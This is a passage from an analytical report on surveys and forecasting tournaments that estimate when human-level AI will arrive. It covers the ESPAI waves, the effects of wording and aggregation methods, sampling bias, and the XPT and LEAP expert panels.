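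AI Impacts fielded the fourth wave in December 2024. According to Portfolio, it sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, then removed 472 people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though that description fits the 2023 wave better. The forecast year for a 50% chance of HLMI moved another five years earlier. The year for FAOL moved 18 years earlier, falling before 2100 for the first time.

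The large samples give a quite precise estimate of respondents' average opinion, but they don't reduce uncertainty about the future. Grace and colleagues point out that the margin of error around the 2023 curve is narrower than in 2022 only because more people answered; the individual forecasts did not move closer together.

### The probability of HLMI by 2100

The 2023 wave allows the best estimate of the probability by 2100. Its pooled curve reaches 50% in 2047 and 90% in 2186, and Adamczewski's reanalysis has it reaching 80% in 2110. The curve therefore climbs an average of 0.48 percentage points a year from 2047 to 2110 and 0.13 points a year from 2110 to 2186. If it flattens steadily, its pace between 2100 and 2110 lies between those two rates, so that decade adds 1.3 to 4.8 points. Subtracting this from 80% leaves a probability by 2100 of 75% to 79%.

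For the 2022 survey, a rougher estimate of the probability by 2100 is about two-thirds. In that survey, the 50% date was 38 years away and the 90% date was 266 years away, seven times as far. In the 2023 survey they were 24 and 163 years away, again a ratio of about seven. The two curves therefore seem to have nearly the same shape, with the 2022 curve stretched over a longer period. In 2022, the year 2100 was about twice as far off as the 50% date. The equivalent year for the 2023 survey is about 2072. A straight line between the known points of the 2023 curve gives 62% for 2072, and the estimate is slightly higher because a flattening curve lies above such a line.

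The same stretching gives estimates for the other two waves, but only one or two points on each wave's curve are available to check it against.

| Wave | HLMI by 2100 | FAOL by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 65% | below 50% |
| 2022 | about 67% | below 50% |
| 2023 | 75% to 79% | 42% to 50% |
| 2024 | about 82% | just over 50% |

The 2024 figure for HLMI assumes that the whole curve moved forward, including its far end. If only the people who already expected HLMI within a few decades brought their dates forward, the 50% date would still come earlier, but the probability by 2100 would remain close to the 2023 figure of about 77%.

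The FAOL column is based on the 50% dates and, for 2023, also on the pooled curve's 10% date of 2037. For 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first wave, also gives the median answers of individuals: 50 years to a 10% chance of full automation, 100 years to a 50% chance and 200 years to a 90% chance. Counted from 2016, those dates are 2066, 2116 and 2216, and linear interpolation between them gives a 37% chance by 2100. Before the 2024 wave, someone who took FAOL as the test of human-level AI would have concluded from ESPAI that it would probably not arrive this century. The 2024 wave put the odds at about even.

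### Why the 90% date falls after 2100

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for a 90% chance of human-level AI was 2075. In ESPAI, the corresponding date was 2288 in 2022 and 2186 in 2023, although the 2023 date for a 50% chance was only a few years later than Müller and Bostrom's. Most of the difference in the 90% dates probably comes from how the researchers combined the answers, rather than from growing doubt.

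Müller and Bostrom reported medians, which ignore how extreme the late answers are, and left out people who answered "never". AI Impacts averages everyone's probability for each year. If 15 of 100 researchers put the chance by 2100 at zero and the other 85 are certain, the average is 85%. It can reach 90% only in a later year for which some of the 15 give a higher probability, and someone who expects human-level AI to take 100 million years adds almost nothing to the average for centuries.

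Less stubborn respondents also produce this effect. Someone who gives a 50% chance by 2060 and a 90% chance by 2300 still pulls the average for 2100 well below 90%. The fixed-years questions stopped at 2063, so the 90% date is the least reliable number in the survey. The probability by 2100 depends less on that date than on the points closer to 2100.

An average of 77% also doesn't show what a typical researcher thinks. It could mean that everybody is 77% sure, or that three-quarters are nearly certain and the rest are nearly certain of the opposite. Grace and colleagues plot a sample of individual curves beside the average, and these vary widely.

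### A date from past progress

AI Impacts also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking respondents what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If 40% of the distance was covered in ten years, for example, the whole distance would take 25 years at the same pace. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for a 50% chance of HLMI and far from the 93 years they gave for FAOL.

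The method goes back to the economist Robin Hanson, who put a similar question to about ten AI experts some years earlier and got a very different result. According to AI Impacts, about half of them thought their area had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous 20 years, and nearly all the others thought it had covered less than 10%. At that pace most areas would need more than 200 years. About ten informal conversations are much weaker evidence than hundreds of written answers, and AI has changed a great deal since Hanson asked.

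But the 19-year projection is not a direct forecast of HLMI. It covers only the respondent's own area, while HLMI requires machines to master every area, so its date would depend on the slowest one. The projection is also probably too long in one respect, because it ignores acceleration. 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

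### Walsh, Gruetzemacher and Zhang

Researchers ran three other surveys of AI specialists between the first two waves of ESPAI. In 2017 Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, surveyed 200 AI experts, 101 robotics experts and 548 non-experts for a paper on technological unemployment. In 2018 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed 164 people at ICML, IJCAI and a conference on human-level AI. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors, and 524 took part. AI Impacts includes 296 of them in its figures on timing.

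| Survey | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Straight-line estimate for 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh, AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 | 83% |
| Walsh, robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 | 76% |
| Walsh, non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 | above 90% |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2046 | 2074 | 2117 | 74% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2039 | 2059 | 2119 | 77% |

The last column is estimated from the two neighbouring dates. Assuming a constant hazard rate instead would raise the four specialist figures by 4 to 7 points. Drawing a line through a group's dates can also mislead if the dates come from different people, as the 2011 Oxford poll showed. A difference of a few points between rows therefore means little.

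Still, the specialists' figures fall between 74% and 83%, a range that also contains the ESPAI estimates for 2023 and 2024. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, partly because some people may have answered more than one survey. Zhang and colleagues drew on the same two conferences as ESPAI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues on one of them. AI Impacts also notes that it merged a few slightly different definitions of human-level AI to make its comparison.

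The 2022 wave of ESPAI has a 50% date of 2060, close to the 2061 of Walsh's AI experts and the 2059 of Zhang and colleagues' respondents, but its 90% date is about 170 years later than theirs. AI Impacts describes the dates in its list as medians. Where that is accurate, a minority of doubters could not have pushed the smaller surveys' 90% dates far into the future, as they did with ESPAI's average.

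Walsh's robotics experts put the 50% date four years later than the AI experts did, and the 90% date nine years later. The difference is small and comes from a small group, but it matters because HLMI and FAOL both include physical work, and none of the six venues ESPAI recruits from is a robotics conference. Respondents who work on language models may underestimate how hard it is to build a machine that can rewire an old house.

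### Who is missing from the samples

Most people AI Impacts invites to its surveys do not answer, and the share who do has halved since 2016. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 people who answered in 2023 with 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

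Most of these traits had no statistically significant link with a person's forecast of HLMI, and neither did career length or number of citations. Region did have a significant link, with respondents who took their first degree in Asia expecting HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found a similar difference.

The effect on the overall forecast is small. About 39% of the people who answered the HLMI question and gave a region had studied in Asia. If such people were 84% as likely to answer as the average person surveyed, their true share of the field would be about 46%. With an 11-year difference in forecasts, giving them 7 more percentage points of weight would bring the date forward by less than a year.

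Correcting for people the survey never invites is harder. It invites only researchers who published at one of the six venues in the previous year, and the companies with the most advanced models have published less and less there. Portfolio reports that the team thinks staff at these companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 wave. Including more of them would presumably make the forecast dates earlier, since the leaders of these companies expect much faster progress than the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate group that answers questions about AI over several years.

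Adding these people would change the 50% date more than the figure for 2100. If they made up a tenth of the sample and were all certain of HLMI by 2100, the 2024 estimate would rise from 82% to 84%. Missing doubters could bias the 2100 estimate more, because an average that is already high has more room to fall than to rise.

The AI Impacts *FAQ* acknowledges that some researchers refuse to take part because of their opinions, and mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that they might make up around 10% of non-respondents. AI Impacts thinks this figure is unlikely and says the effect on the results would be small even if it were right. But a tenth of the about 15,700 non-respondents with working addresses in 2023 would be nearly 1,600 people, more than half as many as the 2,778 who answered.

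If all 1,600 had given HLMI even odds by 2100, the pooled probability would drop from about 77% to 67%. If they had all given HLMI no chance, the probability would drop to 49%. The second case is extreme, because someone may boycott the survey over its organisers or its questions on human extinction and still expect very capable machines. But with a response rate of 15%, the pooled figure could differ by ten points from what a full response would have given, and with a rate of 10% it could differ by more.

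The maximum size of the opposite bias is easier to estimate. Researchers who work on AI safety are probably more willing than average to take part, and perhaps expect HLMI sooner. AI Impacts argues that nearly all of them would say they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, but only 10.3% of respondents said this. Even if all of these respondents were certain of HLMI by 2100, removing them would lower the 77% by less than three points.

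### Newer answers

The newest ESPAI answers are two years old, and AI Impacts published them 21 months after the fieldwork. In April 2026, five months before their publication, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still presented the 2023 wave's date of 2047 as the result of the most recent large survey, although researchers had already moved to 2042 in the unpublished answers. The pooled date once moved by 13 years in 14 months, so a two-year-old answer may be badly out of date.

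The largest survey since then, by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), had about 4,250 respondents, 53% more than the 2023 wave. It is probably the survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio mentions, in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question. That result doesn't show when researchers expect HLMI, because someone can worry more about fake news than about extinction and still expect HLMI by 2050. The survey's response rate was 4%. AI Impacts also objects that O'Donovan and colleagues excluded about 20% of the completed forms, but it removed 23% of its own replies in 2024.

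More recent forecasts of timing come from smaller groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 22.3% thought AGI had already arrived, and Playtech reports that another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Together, 66% thought AGI had already arrived or expected it by about 2031. Only 3.9%, four people out of 103, thought it could not be built.

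These figures can't extend the ESPAI series. Cybernews used a looser definition of AGI that leaves out physical work, and it accepted people who had only contributed to preprints. With 103 respondents, even a random sample could be off by as much as nine points either way. Of the respondents, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% expected AGI within five years or thought it was already here. At least 18% must therefore have believed that the breakthrough would come within five years or had already been made.

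## How wording and statistical method change survey answers

AI Impacts assigns its questions at random, so each wave of ESPAI is also an experiment on wording. In the 2023 wave, two differences in wording each changed the forecast for HLMI, or for something almost identical, more than the seven years of AI progress since the first wave had.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

In 2023, the 837 researchers who answered the fixed-years question about HLMI collectively put the 50% date at 2057, while the 875 who answered the fixed-probabilities question put it at 2040. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups' answers to get the published date of 2047.

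The individual answers, which Adamczewski tabulates, show the same split. When asked for the year in which HLMI becomes as likely as not, the median respondent chose a date 20 years away, but when asked how likely HLMI is within 20 years, the median respondent said 30%. The median reached 50% only for the 40-year question. The effect was just as strong for more ordinary milestones. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gave a 90% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073. In the other group, at least 85% of respondents gave a date well before 2073 for the same 90% chance.

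Nobody has established why this happens. Perhaps people given a list of dates infer that the outcome is still in doubt on each of them, and so avoid very high probabilities. People asked for the year by which the chance reaches 90% may pick one within the range of futures they can easily imagine.

The effect on 2100 is harder to calculate, because the latest year in the fixed-years question was 2063. If each group's curve has roughly the same shape as the combined one, but stretched to reach 50% at that group's own date, the fixed-years group would give HLMI about a 69% chance by 2100 and the fixed-probabilities group about 85%. The two estimates must average about 77%, so if one is too low, the other is too high.

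"How likely is human-level AI by 2100?" is a fixed-years question, which is a reason to lean towards the lower figure. It is also a reason to be wary of the small polls, because the 2009 and 2011 conference polls and Müller and Bostrom all gave respondents probabilities and asked for years, the form that produces earlier dates.

The answer format also seems to affect how many people say "never". About a sixth of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked the "never" box for a 90% chance. AI Impacts asked for a number of years, so respondents had to type "never" themselves. Grace and colleagues recorded each "never" as 100 million years, so we can infer how many there were from the average. For a 90% chance of HLMI, the average was about 457,000 years, which four such answers among 875 would produce. For a 50% chance, the average was 1,310 years, so nobody can have answered "never". The two surveys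 polled different people a decade apart, but the box probably accounts for some of the difference.

### Every task or every occupation

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is even larger. The 50% dates were 75 years apart in 2016, 104 years in 2022, 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024. Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts team still does not know why the gap is so large.

The no-catastrophe condition, which applied only to the HLMI question, can't be the main reason for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, because the gap already appears at early dates. In the fixed-years group, the average probability within ten years was 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL. If respondents regarded the two as the same event and only the condition separated their answers, they would have to think science had at least a two-in-three chance of serious disruption by 2033. The 20-year averages, 34.7% and 12.3%,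 would require nearly the same chance. The condition may well contribute to the gap at 2100, when there has been much more time for disruption to occur.

The order of the questions is a better candidate for explaining the gap between the FAOL and HLMI answers. FAOL respondents first had to consider single occupations and name one that would be among the last to be automated. The most common kinds of answer were computing and mathematical jobs (91), the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39). Someone who has just imagined the hardest case is likely to answer the next question with that case in mind, and FAOL requires every occupation to be automatable, including the hardest. The HLMI question didn't follow such an exercise, so respondents could picture AI in general getting very good. AI Impacts could test this by asking some people about FAOL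 without the preliminary questions.

But the order can't explain everything either, because researchers gave late dates for some single occupations too. In Grace and colleagues' chart of 50% dates from the 2023 survey, HLMI comes before the automation of surgeons and AI researchers, and before a machine solves a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. HLMI means that machines can do *every* task, so it cannot arrive before they can do these.

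The contradiction could mean either that the HLMI date is too early, because "every task" didn't make respondents think of the difficult ones, or that the dates for particular jobs are too late, because people who think about a job in detail notice its obstacles but not the ways around them. The survey answers alone don't show which is right. Grace and colleagues concede that if small changes in wording greatly change the answers, even the group average for any one question may not be an accurate guide.

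Adamczewski prefers to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and to combine the answers, giving each wording equal weight. One argument for this is that, of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both that and the later FAOL date, and the rest gave neither. But combining the answers mixes forecasts that assume no major disruption with forecasts that may not, so the result is neither a conditional nor an unconditional forecast.

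Survey publishers can also make mistakes with wording. Readers of *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that the Forecasting Research Institute had misreported a scenario question.

### From three answers to a group forecast

The gamma distribution, which AI Impacts fits to each respondent's three answers, has the cumulative curve

F(t) = 1 ÷ (Γ(k) θ^k) × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

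Here t is the number of years since the survey, and F(t) is the probability that the milestone has been reached by then. θ stretches or compresses the curve in time, and k sets its shape. The hazard rate is constant when k = 1, rises over time when k > 1, and falls when k < 1. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1.

For each person, a computer looks for the k and θ that minimise the sum of squared errors between the curve and the three answers:

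(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, the median answers in the 2023 fixed-probabilities group. A curve with a constant hazard rate (k = 1, θ = 28.9) gives 16%, 50% and 82%, and its squared errors add up to about 0.009. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 gives 10%, 50% and 88%, which reduces the total to 0.0003. A fitting program would find a slightly better pair of values. The second curve also gives a 97% chance by 2100, although the respondent's last answer was for 2073.

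AI Impacts then averages the curves, and the group's 50% date is the year in which the average F(t) reaches 50%.

Two gamma curves that share a 50% date can still be 20 points apart at 2100:

| | k | θ (years) | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep curve | 2 | 14.3 | 2031 | 2047 | 2079 | 97% |
| Flat curve | 0.5 | 105.5 | 2024 | 2047 | 2166 | 77% |

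A newspaper would report both the steep and the flat curve as "AI experts expect human-level AI by 2047", but the chance that it will not have arrived by 2100 is one in 34 on the steep curve and nearly one in four on the flat one.

The flat curve is close to the published one for 2023, which also passes 80% in 2110. The published curve is an average, so its flatness may come mainly from researchers' disagreement about the date rather than from each researcher's own uncertainty.

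Fitting a gamma distribution also assumes that machines will eventually do every task, even if respondents never said so, because every gamma curve approaches 100%. If a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that this will never happen, the curve fitted to their modest probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead will still eventually climb past 60%. In the fixed-years group, this pushes up the estimate for any late date, including 2100.

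### Does the choice of curve matter?

Adamczewski found that the gamma curve fits some respondents' answers badly. When it can't match all three answers, it tends to match two closely and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to one in 5,000.

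The reason is the measure of error. Squared error treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad everywhere, though the difference between 50% and 55% is minor while the difference between 94% and 99% is a sixfold change in the chance of failure. Adamczewski recommends minimising the log loss instead:

−Σ [pᵢ ln F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − F(tᵢ))]

This penalty grows without limit as the curve approaches certainty about something the respondent thought uncertain. It considerably improved the worst fits. Squared error had produced curves that fit extremely poorly for more than 15% of the responses Adamczewski examined.

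The change affected the group forecast, though, as little as the switch to curves that match all three answers did. Using other standard distributions, such as the Weibull, also made little difference. Adamczewski suggests that most of the original fits were good enough for the bad ones not to matter, but admits not fully understanding why the effect is so small. The result is reassuring about the 2100 forecast, since the worst fits were at the ends of the curve.

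AI Impacts adopted this work as its own reanalysis. Its December 2024 blog post, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Weinstein-Raun, 2024), announced Adamczewski's report, so the two sources count as one study. The report came with open-source code that lets anyone rerun the analysis with different choices. Previously, analysts had to run notebooks by hand in an undocumented order.

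### Mean or median

How analysts combine the curves matters much more. Adamczewski uses the median probability for each year, the one given by the person in the middle, instead of the mean. The median is lower than the mean in early years, when a few people who expect HLMI very soon raise the mean, and higher in later years, when the remaining doubters lower it.

For HLMI and FAOL combined, the median gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, which implies 77% to 80% by 2100. The mean gives 58% to 65% by 2100, halfway between the separate estimates for HLMI and FAOL. Using the median instead of the mean therefore adds roughly 15 percentage points.

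In the FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of researchers with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%. A mean of just under 50% describes almost nobody in either cluster. The median isn't much better, because when the clusters are similar in size, moving a few people from one to the other can swing it from low to high. Opinion on HLMI was less divided.

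Other averages also have problems. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would let a few extreme answers dominate the result. For a 50% chance of HLMI, the mean answer was 1,310 years. Some forecasting researchers recommend the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to confident answers. Given forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, it produces 1.0%, whereas the ordinary mean produces about 5%. But if one respondent says 0%, the whole group's forecast becomes 0%, and many respondents did say 0% or 100%. Capping extreme answers avoids this problem. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean, which the published ESPAI curve uses, roughly matches the geometric mean with every probability capped at about 10% and 90%.

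That refusal is defensible, since people are often overconfident. But the survey itself asked for the year in which respondents would be 90% sure, so it would be odd to distrust anyone who went slightly further. Adamczewski chose the median mainly for convenience, because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years, and reports "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

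Respondents disagree widely, whichever average one uses. Using the median for the combined questions, Adamczewski found that a quarter of respondents gave automation by 2103 a chance of 25% or less, and another quarter were practically certain of it.

### Criticisms of the sample

Critics have also objected to ESPAI's sample, mostly when disputing its figures on human extinction, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The same objections would apply to its dates for human-level AI. Katja Grace, who has led all four waves, answered the main objections in the AI Impacts *FAQ* in October 2025.

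Some have criticized the 2023 survey because only 15% of those invited took part, but Grace replies that this is normal for a survey of its kind. An analysis of 199 online surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but its author expected only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. This is good evidence that AI Impacts did not recruit poorly, but weak evidence against bias, because a normal response rate can still leave out people with particular views. Grace also proposes a more informative test: paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the additional respondents give different answers.

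The second complaint is that respondents dropped out or skipped questions they disliked. Grace's reply is strong. Most of the apparent skipping occurred because respondents were randomly assigned different questions. In 2023, 95% of respondents reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the HLMI question had given HLMI no chance by 2100, the group's estimate would fall only from 77% to about 70%. The reply is weaker for 2022, when 73% finished.

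The 77% figure also leaves out the 15% of people who opened the 2023 survey but answered nothing, 492 in all. Grace points out that they could see at most three pages of questions, and that only the third mentioned extinction. If all 492 had given HLMI no chance, the figure would fall to about 65%, but some may have been too busy to answer.

The third complaint is that people worried about AI safety are more likely to respond. Grace argues that there are too few of them to matter much. In 2022 the team also varied the logos on its invitations, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, well known for its warnings about AI, and the response rate hardly changed. Grace cautions that this was not a careful experiment. The *FAQ* also reports that people who had thought little or not at all about the impact of very advanced AI gave the same median probability of extinction,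 5%, as everyone else.

That is good evidence about extinction, but it doesn't necessarily apply to dates. Grace and colleagues published breakdowns of HLMI dates by region, career length and number of citations, but not by how much thought people had given the subject. For 2100, the better defence is that there were few such respondents.

Grace has the least evidence about researchers who decline the survey because they dislike its focus. The 10% estimate draws on an informal poll that the 2024 survey offered, through a link, to people who didn't want to take part. Twelve people used the link, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

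### How wide the range for 2100 becomes

Grace puts inconsistency between differently worded questions first among the survey's own weaknesses, and the effect on 2100 bears this out. All of the following figures come from the 2023 wave:

| Question | Method | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| FAOL, fixed-years answers only | Mean | 25% to 36% |
| FAOL, both forms | Mean | 42% to 50% |
| HLMI and FAOL, equal weight | Mean | 58% to 65% |
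| HLMI, fixed-years answers only | Mean | about 69% |
| HLMI, both forms | Mean | 75% to 79% |
| HLMI and FAOL, equal weight | Median | 77% to 80% |
| HLMI, fixed-probabilities answers only | Mean | about 85% |
| HLMI, fixed-probabilities answers only | Median | at least 90% |

The first row extends the average answers for 2043 and 2073, assuming the curve does not get steeper. The last row follows directly from the answers, because at least half of that group gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2073.

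Each of these rows is defensible, so the same survey supports figures from about 30% to more than 90%. Using only the question that assumes no major disruption to science narrows the range to between about 69% and 90% or more. The HLMI date contradicts the dates for surgeons and AI researchers, which is a reason to favour the lower part of that range, while the earlier dates in the 2024 wave support the upper part.

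## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and prediction sites

ESPAI respondents answer quickly and alone, and they gain nothing by being accurate. Tournaments, standing panels and prediction sites are meant to improve on this by letting forecasters spend weeks on a question, read each other's arguments, revise their answers and earn money or reputation for accuracy. Organisers can also put the same question to the same people months later, whereas each wave of ESPAI draws a new sample.

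Incentives work best when a question resolves soon, and nobody can pay a forecaster today for being right about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) called tournaments "misaligned" with forecasting such risks because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-run proxies for long-run events are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock then helped run a tournament that tried to address these problems.

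### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) over four months in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The superforecasters had built records of unusually accurate forecasts in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that participants revised their forecasts in teams over four stages and could win prizes for well-argued explanations.

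For the long-run questions, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other capable forecasters will answer. The reasoning is that people who can't coordinate their answers will do best by working out the truth and expecting others to do the same. This lets the institute pay people now for forecasts about 2100, but it also rewards them for making the same mistake as others.

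Participants gave the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2011 and 2012–13 surveys, would affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that AGI exists. Relying on one man's judgement avoided a long definition, though Bostrom would be 127 in 2100, so forecasters had to imagine what he would say. The medians were:

| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
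| Superforecasters | 27 to 32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12 to 15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

This forecast is one of the few made specifically for 2100, so the figure needs no extrapolation. But the sample is tiny. Most of the 169 participants did not answer this question, and the AI experts' median is based on only five people. Experts as a whole were 25 percentage points above the superforecasters for 2050 but only 10 points above them for 2100, so the two groups disagreed more about how soon AGI would come than about whether it would come this century.

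The discussions made superforecasters agree with each other more. The standard deviation of their answers to the Bostrom question fell by 42% over the tournament. The standard deviation of the AI experts' answers roughly tripled, but there were only five experts, so one person changing their mind could explain the increase. The discussions did not bring the two groups closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument about threats to humanity, with incentives to persuade, hardly changed either group's views.

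These forecasts also allow for catastrophes. Hadshar reports that teams' reasons for expecting AGI late included extinction or catastrophe from some other cause, wars, economic downturns and deliberate slowdowns. The superforecasters' 75% is therefore an unconditional probability, and their probability assuming no catastrophe should be somewhat higher.

Another XPT question gave explicit criteria for "advanced AI" and asked when the first such system would appear. A single system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to unmask the machine. It also had to answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median dates were 2060 for a 50% chance and 2120 for a 95% chance. For all experts, they were 2046 and 2097. The typical expert was thus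 at least 95% sure of such a system by 2100, while the typical superforecaster was between 50% and 95% sure. None of the four criteria requires a machine to do a job, so this is a lower standard than human-level AI.

After the tournament closed, participants were far more sceptical in a survey with no scoring or discussion. The survey defined AGI differently, as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation by AI. The median superforecaster gave it a 13% chance by 2070, and the median AI expert 20%. If the hazard rate is constant, 13% by 2070 implies only about 20% by 2100, compared with 75% on the Bostrom question.

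The definition probably explains much of the gap, since full substitution for labour resembles FAOL, for which AI researchers also give late dates. The respondents also differed, with 78 superforecasters answering the later survey and about 30 answering the Bostrom question. But some answers conflict even within the later survey, evidently because wording affects even skilled forecasters. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, while only 26% gave it at least even odds by 2070.

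In January 2023, Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. It defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% of humans who could consult experts. The XPT superforecasters had given 1% for 2030 and 75% for 2100, so the two groups differed much more about the earlier date. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which may account for some of the difference in the early dates.

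### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 as a three-year project. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys, called waves, that each have a theme and record what experts and the public expect of AI and why. *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. It also surveyed 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Fewer than half of the experts were computer scientists or industry professionals, so LEAP's median expert forecast comes from a different mix of people than ESPAI's.

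In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel considered AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost up to five times as much as human labour. This is a lower standard than HLMI in both scope and cost. A footnote to the announcement instead describes the standard as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

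Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Assuming this would happen, experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047.

The dates are easy to misread because they assume AGI arrives this century. The announcement's heading gives a "median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but multiplying that 50% chance by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives an overall chance of 40% by 2050. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts the overall 50% date at about 2057. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people.

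The remaining 20% covers every other outcome, including AGI arriving after 2100 or never, a catastrophe intervening, and the panel failing to reach a majority about a system that already met the definition. LEAP's announcement mentions no instruction to set catastrophes aside, so the 80% is probably unconditional as well.

Superforecasters' odds of AGI by mid-century roughly doubled between 2022 and 2026, from 20.5% by 2050 in the XPT to about 40% by 2047, as implied by the LEAP figures. Their odds for 2100 rose only from 75% to 80%. The people and definitions changed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the remaining doubt about 2100 is not about the speed of progress. If that doubt were about speed, faster progress since 2022 would have reduced it more.

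LEAP can also track the same people over time. In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, panelists used the writer Nate Silver's ten-level Technological Richter Scale to forecast AI's impact by 2040. On this scale, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The institute repeated the question in the eighth wave, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered, a change in who took part can't explain the rise, though it might explain shifts between ESPAI surveys. Of those who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

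Later waves included conditional questions that reach 2100, but the condition was a rate of AI progress, not the absence of a catastrophe. In June and July 2026, panelists forecast life expectancy in the United States. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the experts' median for 2100 as 85 years if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 95 if it is rapid. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) likewise gives the chance of a global catastrophe conditional on the rate of AI progress. To estimate the probability of AGI given no catastrophe, the institute would have to ask panelists to assume that no catastrophe occurs and then forecast AGI.

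### The dispute over the scenario question

LEAP panelists often forecast what the panel will say rather than what will happen, and this led to the institute's best-known mistake. One question in the 2025 white paper described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. The white paper wrongly reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

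Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem, and titotal, another member, wrote a full analysis of it. There are three different questions here:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The white paper's text answered the first question and its footnote described the second, but the panel had answered the third.

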